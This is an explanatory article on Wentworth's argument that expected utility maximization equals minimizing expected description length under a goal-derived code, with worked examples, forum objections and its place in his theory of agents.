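# John Wentworth's "Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization": the argument, its use in his theory of agents, and its reception

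## What the post claims and the ideas it builds on

On 18 February 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong as johnswentworth, published *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. The post connects expected utility, from decision theory, with message length, from information theory. Wentworth claims that acting to maximize expected utility is the same as acting to minimize the average number of bits (0s and 1s) needed to describe the world, using a code that gives better states shorter descriptions.

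Wentworth works on the mathematics of agents, an interest he traced partly to biology in an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Biologists describe the bacterium E. coli as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their mathematical models are simple dynamical systems with the occasional feedback loop, and they have no method for deriving anything like a goal from those equations. The 2021 post, part of his sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, addresses the narrower problem that information theory has no notion of a goal. Wentworth wanted to give it one. He considers information theory a much firmer foundation for probability than coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices no other strategy dominates can be represented as an expected utility maximizer.

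### Optimization as steering into few states

The post starts from the intuition that optimizing means steering the world from many possible starting points into one of a few end states. Two earlier writers had already tried to make this intuition precise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring optimization by the fraction of possible outcomes that an agent would rank at least as high as the one that occurred. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction. If 4 out of 1,024 possible arrangements are at least as good as the actual one, the fraction is one in 256 and the power is 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction. The calculation needs only a ranking and some measure of the space of outcomes, which stands in for what would be likely without optimization. Yudkowsky also linked optimization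 to compression, but for an observer trying to predict events. Knowing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the observer's description of the future. If it doesn't, treating the thing as an optimizer has no predictive benefit.

Yudkowsky measured optimization by how improbable the outcome is. Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) looks instead at whole physical systems and whether they are robust to disturbance. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of configurations toward a small set of target configurations, and keeps that tendency when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the crew puts up new ones in the morning. This robustness has limits, since scrambling the atoms thoroughly enough would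 destroy the crew. No part of the system has to be "the optimizer". A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts, and so does a growing tree, although it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree does the optimizing.

Wentworth borrowed the house example and redescribed it in terms of code length. Many different arrangements of lumber end up as the same finished house, even if somebody moves the lumber ten feet to the left. If a probabilistic model says there is probably a house, an efficient code for that model has short strings for states of the world with a house and longer strings for states with piles of lumber. Turning the lumber into a house therefore reduces the number of bits that code needs to describe the world. Wentworth added that readers who found this trivial and obvious had probably understood it.

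### Expected utility and its arbitrary units

A utility function u gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. When an action could lead to several states, its expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability: E[u(X)] = Σ P(x)·u(x), where the sum runs over the possible states x. An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest average.

Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural unit or zero point. Suppose a landowner gives an empty plot a utility of 0, a shed 4 and a house 10. One builder will certainly deliver a shed, for an expected utility of 4. Another has an even chance of delivering a house or nothing, for an expected utility of 5, so the landowner takes the gamble. If we multiply every utility by 3 and add 7, the expected utilities become 19 and 22, and the landowner still takes the gamble. Multiplying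 every utility by a positive number a and adding a number b never changes the order of the options, because E[a·u + b] = a·E[u] + b.

It follows that no gain in utility is large or small in itself. In a reply to the commenter localdeity, Wentworth pointed out that a utility function multiplied by 0.00001 still represents the same preferences, so one can compare a change in utility only with other changes in the same function. His proof also relies on the freedom to stretch and shift a utility function to turn it into a code.

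### Codes, entropy and divergence

A code assigns each possible state its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, and short codewords are scarce. When codewords follow one another without gaps, a reader has to be able to tell where each one stops. If "0" is a codeword, then no other codeword can begin with 0, which rules out half of all possible strings. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter of them, and a codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^(−L). The average length is smallest when each state's share equals its probability p, so 2^(−L) = p and L = −log₂ p. A state with probability 1/2 gets 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 gets about 10.

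Wentworth illustrated this principle with Morse code, in which the common letter e is a single dot and the rare letter q takes four symbols. Most probabilities give a fractional number of bits, which no single string can have, but encoding many samples together makes the rounding error per sample negligible. The formula can also be used to recover the probabilities from the lengths in an optimal code, so choosing a code is equivalent to choosing a probability distribution.

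Entropy is the smallest average number of bits that any code needs for a given distribution, H = −Σ p(x)·log₂ p(x). For a fair coin it is 1 bit per toss. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, heads takes 0.415 bits and tails takes 2, for an average of 0.81. The average is lower because the biased coin is more predictable.

If we record tosses of the fair coin with the biased coin's code, the average rises to 1.21 bits, because heads and tails come up equally often. This average is the expected code length, or cross-entropy, −Σ p(x)·log₂ q(x), where p is the distribution the states follow and q is the one for which the code is optimal. The 0.21 bits in excess of the fair coin's entropy are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x)·log₂(p(x)/q(x)). Expected code length therefore always equals entropy plus KL divergence. The divergence is never negative, and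 it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The order of the two distributions matters. Recording the biased coin in the fair coin's code takes 1 bit per toss instead of the minimum 0.81, an excess of 0.19 bits. Swapping the coins makes the excess 0.21. Leon Lang noted in a review of the post that Wentworth reversed the two distributions in his KL term and left a minus sign out of a code length. Both are notational errors, and the argument still holds once they are corrected.

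### Two models, neither of them the optimizer's

The formal statement needs four ingredients. X is the world state, the variables that describe the part of the world under optimization. θ stands for the parameters that can vary, such as a choice of action. M1(θ) is a model that gives the actual distribution of X for each value of θ. M2 is the target model, and its role is to supply the code. An optimizer takes in some θ and returns a θ′ such that

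E[−log P(X | M2) | M1(θ′)] ≤ E[−log P(X | M2) | M1(θ)],

with equality only if θ already gives the smallest possible value. On each side M2 sets the length of every state's description and M1 sets how often each state turns up.

Take a building site with four possible states and a target model that favours the house:

| State of the site | Probability under M2 | Codeword | Bits | Probability under M1, no crew | Probability under M1, with crew |
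|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Frame only | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Stacked lumber | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Scattered lumber | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Here θ is the decision whether to hire a crew. The expected code length is 3 bits without a crew and 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.25 bits with one, so hiring the crew is an optimizing step. Hiring changes the site but not the code. M2 would be a very poor forecast of a site with no crew, since it assigns probability 1/2 to a house that nobody is building. Wentworth deliberately uses a "wrong" model because the goal is to push the world into states that have short descriptions under it.

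The definition doesn't specify how θ relates to the world. M1 can treat θ as evidence to condition on, as in evidential decision theory, or as an outside intervention, as in causal decision theory. The definition does require that the improvement from θ to θ′ work from many different starting values, which is Wentworth's counterpart to Flint's disturbances. Nobody has to choose θ. It could change over time under the laws of physics, and the definition would apply as long as successive values kept satisfying the inequality. In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth remarked that his 2021 post "doesn't involve an optimizer". The post covers things undergoing optimization, whether or not something separate is optimizing them.

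According to Wentworth, neither M1 nor M2 is the optimizer's own model. M1 belongs to an outside observer, or to a "God's-eye view", and M2 specifies what the optimization pushes the world toward. It is easy to misread M1 as the agent's beliefs and M2 as its picture of the world it wants. Wentworth clarified this in reply to Jeffrey Ladish's comment on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal. Ladish had asked how M2, if it is a model of the world, fits with the intuition that advanced intelligences will converge on a shared model even when their goals differ.

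An optimizer's knowledge would instead appear in how θ depends on its surroundings. Wentworth suspected that a subsystem can lower the expected code length only so far while ignoring the rest of its environment. To lower it further, the subsystem would have to make θ respond to other variables, which would require an internal model. He thought this model, rather than M2, was likely to converge. Two builders with opposite tastes in architecture could then agree about how lumber behaves but have quite different M2s.

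### A good world need not be a simple one

Wentworth measures description length using one particular code, which comes from the agent's goal. His claim therefore doesn't imply that every agent wants a dull universe. It would imply that if "description length" had its ordinary meaning, by which a blank wall is easier to describe than a city.

The commenter Sonata Green tested this with the example of someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes for pigeons as possible. Each added hole makes the wall more complex, because it increases the number of possible arrangements. Green asked whether optimizing the wall therefore lengthens its description. Wentworth replied that one should use an M2 that assigns very long codes to smooth walls. Walls full of holes will also need long codes, because there are so many such walls, but the smooth wall's code can be even longer.

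An example shows that this is possible. Suppose the wall has ten places, each either smooth or with a hole in one of four shapes. There are 4^10, or about a million, ways to fill every place with a hole, but only one way to leave the whole wall smooth. Suppose also that M2 treats the places independently, giving "smooth" a probability of 1/16 and each shape of hole 15/64. A smooth place then takes 4 bits and a hole about 2.1, so each hole saves about 1.9 bits. The blank wall takes 40 bits and any completely filled wall about 21, even though "blank" is by far the shorter description in English.

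Sonata Green then asked about a wall with no upper limit on the number of holes, where code lengths would have to keep shrinking without falling below zero. This is a real difficulty, but it comes from infinite sets of states, not from complexity.

The choice of variables in X matters as much as the choice of code. Another commenter, tailcalled, described a server slowed by a badly written algorithm. When someone improves the algorithm, the freed capacity immediately goes to a wide range of unknown but presumably useful tasks, so the server's activity becomes more varied and seemingly harder to describe. Wentworth answered that the optimization target is compressed, not the whole system. In this case the target would probably be the program's running time, with its output held constant.

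Letting the goal determine the code deals with the pigeon wall, but it also makes the definition very permissive. In the 2024 discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the commenter keith_wynroe observed that one can take any system, find its long-term effects on some distant region, and pick a code that gives exactly those effects the shortest descriptions. The system then minimizes description length by construction. keith_wynroe therefore thinks it makes no sense to call a system an optimizer except relative to a coding scheme.

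## How to turn a utility function into a code

Wentworth's post defines optimization relative to a given target model, M2. An expected utility maximizer has a utility function u instead, so the equivalence depends on a method for constructing M2 from u. For example, a simplified building site might hold a finished house, a half-built house or just lumber, with all the unused lumber treated as one state. The landowner gives these three states utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

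After listing the states and their utilities, choose a positive number α. Any positive number will do here, and ln 2 (about 0.69) makes the arithmetic easy, because exp(u × ln 2) is just 2^u. Then give each state the weight exp(αu(x)). The weights come to 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, so dividing each by that total turns them into probabilities:

P(x | M2) = exp(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(αu(x)).

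The code length of a state is −log₂ P(x | M2), as in any optimal code.

| State | Utility | Weight | Probability under M2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | 0.81 |
| Half-built | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 1.81 |
| Lumber | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 2.81 |

The recipe uses an exponential because an outcome's code length is the negative logarithm of its probability. The landowner values the step from lumber to a half-built house as much as the step from a half-built house to a finished one, so both steps should save the same number of bits. Each bit saved doubles the probability, so equal steps in utility must multiply the probability by equal factors.

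To compare the actions, we average the code lengths, weighted by the probabilities M1 gives the three states under each action. Action A, for example, has an expected code length of 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 1.81 + 0.1 × 2.81 = 1.21 bits.

| Action | House | Half-built | Lumber | Expected utility | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.21 bits |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.31 bits |
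| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 bits |

C comes first on both measures, then A, then B.

### Why the two rankings always agree

Taking the logarithm of the formula for P(x | M2) gives the length of any state's description:

−log₂ P(x | M2) = log₂ Z − (α / ln 2) × u(x).

Averaging both sides over the states that an action produces gives

E[−log₂ P(X | M2) | M1(θ)] = log₂ Z − (α / ln 2) × E[u(X) | M1(θ)].

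Z depends on the utilities and on α but not on θ, so it is the same for every action. Since α is positive, an action with higher expected utility has a lower expected code length, and actions with equal expected utility have equal expected code lengths. With α = ln 2 the formula reduces to 2.81 minus the expected utility.

Turning a target model into a utility function is easier. If u(x) = log P(x | M2), expected utility is the expected code length with its sign changed. (A state with zero probability under M2 would need a utility of minus infinity.) The four-state site in the previous section had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so its utilities in base-two logarithms are −1, −2, −3 and −3. Adding 3 to each gives 2, 1, 0 and 0. With α = ln 2, the recipe turns these into weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, which normalize to the original probabilities.

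The finished house takes 1 bit in that version and 0.81 bits in this one, although its utility is 2 in both, only because the earlier table counted stacked and scattered lumber as separate states. How finely one divides up the world affects the length of a description but not the ranking of the actions.

Ortega and Braun (2009) had already given the same formula, with the same free α and the same normalizing sum, in *A conversion between utility and information*. They derived it from three requirements on rewards: a reward is a real number, the reward for two events together is the reward for one plus the reward for the other given the first, and more probable events have higher rewards. Only a positive multiple of the logarithm of probability meets all three. The third requirement suited their purpose, which was to attribute preferences to a system based on which histories it tends to produce.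 Wentworth doesn't need that requirement, because his M2 isn't a forecast.

### The free choice of α

Every positive α gives a different target model for the same preferences. If the landowner doubles α to 2 ln 2, the weights become 16, 4 and 1, and M2 gives the house a probability of 76%, the half-built house 19% and the lumber 5%. The codes for these outcomes are now 0.39, 2.39 and 4.39 bits long. Actions A, B and C have expected code lengths of 1.19, 1.39 and 0.39 bits, so their ranking doesn't change. But the gaps between them double, from 0.1 to 0.2 bits between A and B, and from 0.4 to 0.8 bits between A and C.

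Doubling α has the same effect as doubling every utility, so a saving of "0.4 bits" means little until someone fixes α. Wentworth noted that the model M2 allows the same freedom. If all its probabilities are raised to the same positive power and rescaled to add up to 1, the new model leads to the same behaviour.

The parameter α controls how sharply M2 favours the best states. A very large α puts nearly all the probability on the best state, and an α close to zero spreads it almost evenly over all the states. Ortega and Braun (2011) described both extremes in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, but their α, which they compared to a temperature, corresponds to 1/α in Wentworth's notation. The value of α doesn't affect which action has the shortest expected code length, but it matters a great deal once we split that length into parts.

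### Entropy plus divergence

As the coin example showed, expected code length is entropy plus KL divergence. Here, those terms are H(X), the entropy of X under M1, and D(M1‖M2). Wentworth reads this as dividing the optimizer's task into making X more predictable and making its distribution resemble M2. The second part supports his description of an expected utility maximizer as "trying to make the world look like a particular model".

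The building site example shows why that description must be read carefully. The table below uses α = ln 2 again and adds an action D, which produces the three states with exactly the probabilities M2 assigns them.

| Action | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence from M2 | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.16 | 0.05 | 1.21 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
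| D | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |

C is the best action and has the largest divergence. D makes the site match M2 exactly and is the worst of the four. A landowner who cared only about matching M2 would choose D, which leaves a pile of lumber one time in seven, over C, which always produces a finished house.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) treat these as two different kinds of goal. An "evidence objective" maximizes the expected log probability of outcomes under a desired distribution, which is Wentworth's criterion. A "divergence objective" minimizes only the KL term. In a simulation, they optimized a predicted distribution under each objective, using a desired distribution with two humps. The evidence objective produced an extremely narrow spike at the higher hump, while the divergence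 objective reproduced both humps almost perfectly. They connect the second pattern with probability matching, in which people in some experiments choose an option on about 90% of trials if it is rewarded 90% of the time, although always choosing it would earn more.

The algebra shows what a pure divergence minimizer wants. Subtracting the entropy from the expected code length leaves

D(M1‖M2) = log₂ Z − (α / ln 2) × E[u(X)] − H(X),

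so minimizing the divergence means maximizing expected utility plus a bonus for unpredictability. Ortega and Braun call the combined quantity "free utility", and M2 is the distribution that maximizes it. The bonus counts for less as α grows. At 2 ln 2, action A still has the smallest divergence, 0.04 bits against 0.39 for C. At 3 ln 2 the order changes, and C's 0.19 bits beat A's 0.23. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) contains a proof of the general result: actions that minimize divergence from this kind of target also maximize expected reward in the limit where the scale factor goes to infinity. If several actions tie on reward, the one with the most entropy wins. So the choice of α, which never affects the ranking by expected code length, can decide the ranking by resemblance.

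An anonymous commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that if θ can impose any distribution on X, the optimizer will put probability 1 on the state with the highest utility, and the entropy will be zero. The commenter thought this made the decomposition less interesting, because it was "all about the entropy term" and the optimizer never has to balance the entropy and KL terms, as a statistician balances bias and variance. Wentworth agreed that he hadn't intended any such balance, but replied that the KL term determines which state the optimizer picks. In the building site example, putting probability 1 on the house, the half-built house or the pile of lumber always gives zero entropy, but the divergences are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits respectively, so the optimizer picks the house.

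### Holding the entropy fixed

If every available action leaves X with the same entropy, the two goals coincide. Suppose the landowner can choose only between A and a builder who delivers a house with probability 0.2, a half-built house with 0.7 and lumber with 0.1. These are A's probabilities in a different order, so the entropy is again 1.16 bits. A is better by half a bit, whether we measure by expected code length or by divergence, so the better action is also the one that makes the site look more like M2.

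Wentworth suggests thermodynamics as a setting where the entropy of X cannot be reduced. But a lower limit on entropy isn't quite enough, because a divergence minimizer may choose an action that raises entropy for the entropy bonus. The entropy has to be equal across the actions being compared.

He also offers a way to make the entropy of X equal across the agent's choices in any problem, by adding variables to X. In his example, an agent determines an outcome X0 by either flipping a coin or rolling a die. The entropy of X0 is 1 bit with the coin and log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, with the die. He then redescribes the problem so that the coin flip and the die roll both happen every time, and the agent only chooses which result to copy into X0. Let X be the triple (X0, coin, die). The coin and die have 12 equally likely combinations, and the combination and the agent's choice together determine X0.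 The entropy of X is therefore log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, whichever result the agent copies. The enlarged target model, M2′, keeps M2's probabilities for X0 and treats the 12 combinations as equally likely and independent of X0.

Describing X in the new code takes log₂ 12 bits more than describing X0 in the old one, because the code must also record the coin and the die. Subtracting the entropy of X, also log₂ 12, leaves the divergence:

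D(M1′‖M2′) = (expected code length of X0 + log₂ 12) − log₂ 12 = expected code length of X0.

Suppose the coin's faces are marked 1 and 2, and an agent is indifferent between all six numbers on the die. M2 is then uniform over the six numbers. In the original problem, the die has zero divergence from M2 and the coin has 1.58 bits, so a divergence minimizer would choose the die even though the agent has no preference. On the enlarged space, both options have a divergence of 2.58 bits, so the minimizer is indifferent too.

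The device works beyond coins and dice because any random outcome can be written as a fixed function of the choice that influences it and some noise independent of that choice. This standard result is called the functional representation lemma, and *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations* (2023) states it in general form. With finitely many actions, we can construct the noise directly. On the building site, we draw one result in advance from each of A, B and C, and the landowner's choice selects which draw becomes real. The three draws have a combined entropy of 2.16 bits whatever the landowner chooses. A uniform code records their six possible combinations in 2.58 bits, so each divergence on the enlarged space is the old expected code length plus 0.43 bits. That gives 1.64 for A, 1.74 for B and 1.24 for C, so C is now the closest to the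 target.

This gives an exact theorem: every expected utility problem with finitely many states and actions is also a problem of minimizing KL divergence, with no need to send α to infinity. But it doesn't make the preferred world resemble M2 in any ordinary sense, because the divergence on the enlarged space equals the old divergence of X0 from M2, plus the entropy of X0, plus a constant. The entropy comes back because M2′ treats the outcome as independent of the noise, while in reality the noise and the choice together determine it. A less predictable outcome depends more on the noise, so it is further from M2′. The penalty for unpredictability therefore remains, and C still produces a house every time, although M2 gives houses a probability of only 4/7.

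The commenter Edouard Harris gave a general version in which the added variable is independent of X0. Adding it leaves the probabilities of X0 under M1 unchanged, and the enlarged target model is uniform over the added variable. Wentworth confirmed that "the construction is correct" and remarked that one could equally well leave M2 as it was and apply it only to the original part of X. The construction also needs a condition that Harris did not list. Because the entropies of independent variables add up, the entropy of the added variable has to change with θ by exactly enough to cancel any change in the entropy of X0. With the coin and the die, whichever device is not chosen does this automatically. On the building site the modeller has to arrange it. If A comes with no extra noise, B has to come with 0.16 bits of it and C with 1.16, so a builder who makes the house more certain has to make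 something else less certain.

### Utilities with no upper limit

This assumes that Z is finite, which is always true when there are finitely many states with finite utilities. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that typical utility functions, such as pleasure minus pain or the number of paperclips, have no upper or lower limit, whereas code lengths can't go below zero. An agent that minimizes bits therefore seems to have a best possible state, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible has none.

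Rohin Shah replied with an intuition. If at most 10 paperclips are possible, it might take 100 bits to specify the unoptimized world and 1 bit to specify the perfectly optimized one. If 10^100 are possible, the world must be enormous, and the unoptimized state might take 10^101 bits, but the optimized state still takes 1. The description of the unoptimized state gets longer as more improvement becomes possible, so the lower limit of zero bits doesn't restrict how much the world can improve. Kokotajlo accepted this, but pressed Wentworth about a classical utilitarian for whom every state has another that is a zillion times better. Any M2 would have at least one state with the shortest code, but this utilitarian has no best state.

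Wentworth, who said he had spent about a day thinking about the objection, first answered half of it. Utilities with no lower bound cause no trouble, because the exponential turns very negative utilities into probabilities close to zero. If an agent wants as few paperclips as possible, with u(X) = −X and α = ln 2, the code for X paperclips takes X + 1 bits, even though the list of states is infinite. The construction fails when the weights add up to infinity, which can happen even with bounded utilities, such as when every whole number of paperclips has utility 1. This exposes a gap in Ortega and Braun's theorem, which covers countably infinite sets of states and requires only that desirability have an upper bound. Wentworth's example meets that condition but has no normalized M2.

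His solution for the paperclip case was to approach the infinite world through finite ones. Allow only paperclip counts X below some number n, with a utility of 1 per paperclip. The weights then have a finite sum, and the code length, in natural logarithms, is

−log P(X | Mₙ) = log[(1 − e^(αn)) / (1 − e^α)] − αX.

With α = ln 2, this is log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − X in bits, or very nearly n − X. In a world with room for 10 paperclips, having none takes about 11 bits and having all 10 takes about 1, much as Shah described. As n grows, the length for any particular X goes to infinity. But the part that grows is the same for every X, so Wentworth proposed treating it as a reference point and recording only how many bits each state needs relative to it. Twelve paperclips take 2 bits less than ten in every finite world, and also in the limit. Formally, this means leaving the distribution unnormalized, as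 Bayesian statisticians sometimes do with "improper" distributions, and the length that remains is −αX.

That remainder is the utility function multiplied by −α, and it is no longer a code length. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives two conditions for a code-length function L: no length is negative, and the sum of 2^(−L) over all states is at most 1. The paperclip remainder is negative for every X above zero, and its sum is infinite. No other code would work for paperclips or for Sonata Green's endless pigeon wall, even if lengths could include fractions of a bit. If some state has a code of L bits and infinitely many states are better, each better state needs a shorter code, so it adds more than 2^(−L) to the sum, which therefore exceeds 1.

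Wentworth compared his reference point to the usual treatment of continuous quantities in information theory, where an exact real number also takes infinitely many bits and one drops a term that depends only on the precision of measurement. The comparison holds for differences in length between two values but fails for the divergence. A continuous probability density still adds up to 1, and the KL divergence between two such densities is never negative. The unnormalized paperclip distribution has no finite total. The "divergence" between it and a guaranteed outcome of X paperclips is −αX, which falls without limit as X increases, so it can't measure closeness to a model. Comparing actions by the bits they save still ranks them correctly if their expected utilities are finite, but this is just comparing their expected utilities multiplied by α.

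## Using the equivalence in a theory of agents

Wentworth ended the 2021 post with uses he hoped the equivalence might have. He imagined that purely information-theoretic coherence theorems exist but have not yet been found. In them, negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, might replace money as a universal resource. He also thought the formulation could suit embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. It does at least have no built-in boundary between agent and environment.

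### Why coherence theorems need something like money

The claim that a system maximizes expected utility can be empty. A rock, for example, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. Coherence theorems avoid this problem because they concern what a system gives up. Suppose a collector pays a dollar to swap a stamp for a coin, another to swap the coin for a medal, and a third to swap the medal for the original stamp. She now has the same stamp and three fewer dollars. If dollars are useful for other things, she has done badly however she values stamps, coins and medals.

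The argument depends on a limited resource that an agent can spend in many ways. Wentworth calls this resource a "measuring stick", because a system that wastes it does worse than it could under any utility function that makes the resource worth having. The agent's trade-offs in spending it also reveal the agent's beliefs. In the comments on his *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth compared the method to working out a market's probabilities for a future stock price from the stock's option prices. He wanted to know in what sense E. coli approximates an expected utility maximizer and a rock doesn't, and he thought coherence theorems gave the right kind of answer.

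But bacteria don't have dollars, so energy is an obvious substitute. localdeity's comments on the 2021 post show why bits of description length can't simply replace energy. If a wall has 10 rows of 10 cubbyholes, there are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 identical heavy rocks in them. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each wants a single arrangement, which is about 44 bits of optimization, but filling the top row takes far more energy.

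Wentworth replied that energy matters here because people could use it to improve something else. If using it on the rocks leaves some other part of the world with a long description, the top row has a hidden penalty in bits. localdeity wasn't persuaded. The same energy could turn one huge die to a chosen face or a thousand small dice to chosen faces, and the second job narrows the possibilities far more (about 2,585 bits against 2.6). One can include the battery in X and give its charged states short codes, but then M2 has to include an exchange rate in bits between a charged battery and a row of rocks, which the measuring stick was supposed to provide.

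### A "very weak" selection theorem

In September 2021 Wentworth proposed a research program on selection theorems, his term for theorems about what kinds of agent a process such as evolution, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour in some broad class of environments. The Kelly criterion is an example. Among gamblers who can stake any part of their wealth on a series of independent bets, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth get the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. The theorem predicts which gamblers will end up with most of the money, though it gives nobody a reason to want log wealth.

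Wentworth asked three questions about any agent. What mathematical objects represent its goals and its model of the world (representation)? What goes into and comes out of each of those parts (interfaces)? And how do they correspond to the low-level physical system (embedding)? His answers for some existing results were roughly these:

| Result | Representation | Interfaces | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
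| Coherence theorems | Utility function and probability distribution | Observations and bet outcomes in, actions out | Behavioural equivalence; all contact with the environment is through bets |
| Kelly criterion | Probability distribution, with log wealth as the utility | The same, with changes in wealth as the outcomes | The same |
| Gooder Regulator theorem, about the best design for a controller with limited memory | World model as a probability distribution | Observations update the model | The theorem assumes a causal diagram and shows that one part of it acts as a model |
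| Utility maximization as description length minimization | Expected utility or description length | Arbitrary | None, or arbitrary |

He called the last of these a "(very weak) Selection Theorem". It excludes no agents, since the rock also has an M2, though one would expect a selection theorem to exclude some. He added that the result can describe the selection process instead of the selected agent. For example, if a farmer breeds hens for eggs, M2 can give short codes to flocks that lay well without specifying anything about what goes on inside a hen.

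Wentworth saw more promise in what the result allows a goal to depend on. Coherence theorems assign utilities only to outcomes an agent can bet on, whereas economists and AI researchers routinely write utility functions over whole states of the world. In his October 2021 post he called this a blind spot, but he didn't think the practice was wrong, because human values also seem to be about things nobody could bet on directly. For example, someone may want a friend to be happy, but we can only infer happiness, so no observation would settle a bet on it.

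Edouard Harris objected that we can still model such an agent as choosing between lotteries over states of the world, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem. Wentworth answered that the lottery's probabilities then have to come from outside the theorem and need not be the agent's own. The 2021 equivalence allows X to consist of any variables, so he thought it offered "exactly the sort of goal input type signature I expect for humans". This is an advantage over bets, but it comes from leaving X unspecified. The equivalence gives no reason to think that a person's goals concern one set of variables rather than another, and an observer must already know how the friend's happiness depends on θ to write down M1.

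### Steering things that are far away

The post is the third of eight in Wentworth's sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*. The fourth, *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), deals with the rock, which arguably optimizes itself but leaves a room much the same when thrown into it. Wentworth therefore looks for systems that optimize things many intermediate layers away, such as a person who plans a party weeks before any guests arrive. Only a small summary of what the planner does reaches the party, and Wentworth proposes treating that summary as the planner's actions.

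One objection is that a utility function over distant things can always be converted into one over nearby actions, by setting u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)], the expected utility of X if the agent does A. Wentworth accepts this but points out that the conversion doesn't generally work in reverse. Nearly anything optimizes something nearby, but far fewer things optimize something far away. The commenter aysja found it hard to say where such a system begins and ends. If a person presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, the rock affects distant things too. Bacteria pose a different problem, because they seem agent-like but follow chemicals right next to them.

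The next post, *Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance*, concerns how an agent's influence changes as it passes through a system. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between two distributions can't increase when both pass through the same noisy process. Suppose a switch would be on or off with equal probability if nobody touched it, and an agent turns it on. This moves the switch's distribution 1 bit away from the default. If a relay copies the switch with a 10% chance of error, the relay's distribution is only 0.53 bits from its default, and the distribution of a second relay that copies the first in the same way is 0.32 bits from its own. *The "Measuring Stick of Utility" Problem* then returns to the question of what could replace money in a system that has none. Wentworth had earlier suggested looking for an answer in Alex Turner's theorems on instrumental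 convergence, which show that the best strategies for most goals involve similar, power-seeking actions.

### The agent-like structure problem

According to Thomas Kwa, a commenter on the 2021 post, the sequence was meant to end in a theorem that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. In 2022 Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did, or who disproved it and proved a well-motivated weaker version. The prize was to shrink to zero over about a year.

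In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) set out the terms on which he would be willing to judge entries. A search process takes a problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. A world model takes observations and answers the search process's queries. Each has to be a module, which means that practically all information passing between it and the rest of the system goes through those inputs and outputs. An entry also has to use a framework that could describe the everyday world, so it can't assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Behavioural equivalence "gets no credit", which rules out the standard coherence theorems.

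The 2021 equivalence can't establish the conclusion either, because the conclusion is about what is inside the system and the post has no terms for describing that. Expected code length depends only on the code and the outcome distribution M1(θ). Replacing a planner with an enormous table that lists the same action for every situation would change neither, so the table would score exactly as well as the planner. The post does help state the premise, by defining "steering into a small set of states".

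Wentworth's reasons for expecting the conclusion to hold concern selection. In his October 2021 post he borrowed an informal argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained systems that themselves carry out optimization. A choice that training builds into a system has to work in every environment the system might meet, while choices the system makes later can depend on what it has observed. When the best action varies a lot between environments, selection should therefore favour systems that do some of the searching themselves.

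Alex Flint, whose definition of optimizing systems Wentworth had drawn on, replied to the 2022 post with a construction in which the two modules are hard to find. Suppose an agent first fits a world model by gradient descent, improving it in small steps, and then improves a plan in the same way. Flint's alternative begins with some plan p and repeats three operations. It samples N world models m₁, …, m_N, scores how well each fits the data, and uses those scores as weights w₁, …, w_N in an update to the plan:

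p ← p + η · Σ wᵢ ∇V(p, mᵢ),

where V is how well the plan would do if that model were true, ∇ gives the direction in which changing p improves V fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Flint argued that this should converge to the same plan as the original agent. But it never stores a best world model or a distribution over models, and someone reading its machine code might struggle to separate modelling from planning.

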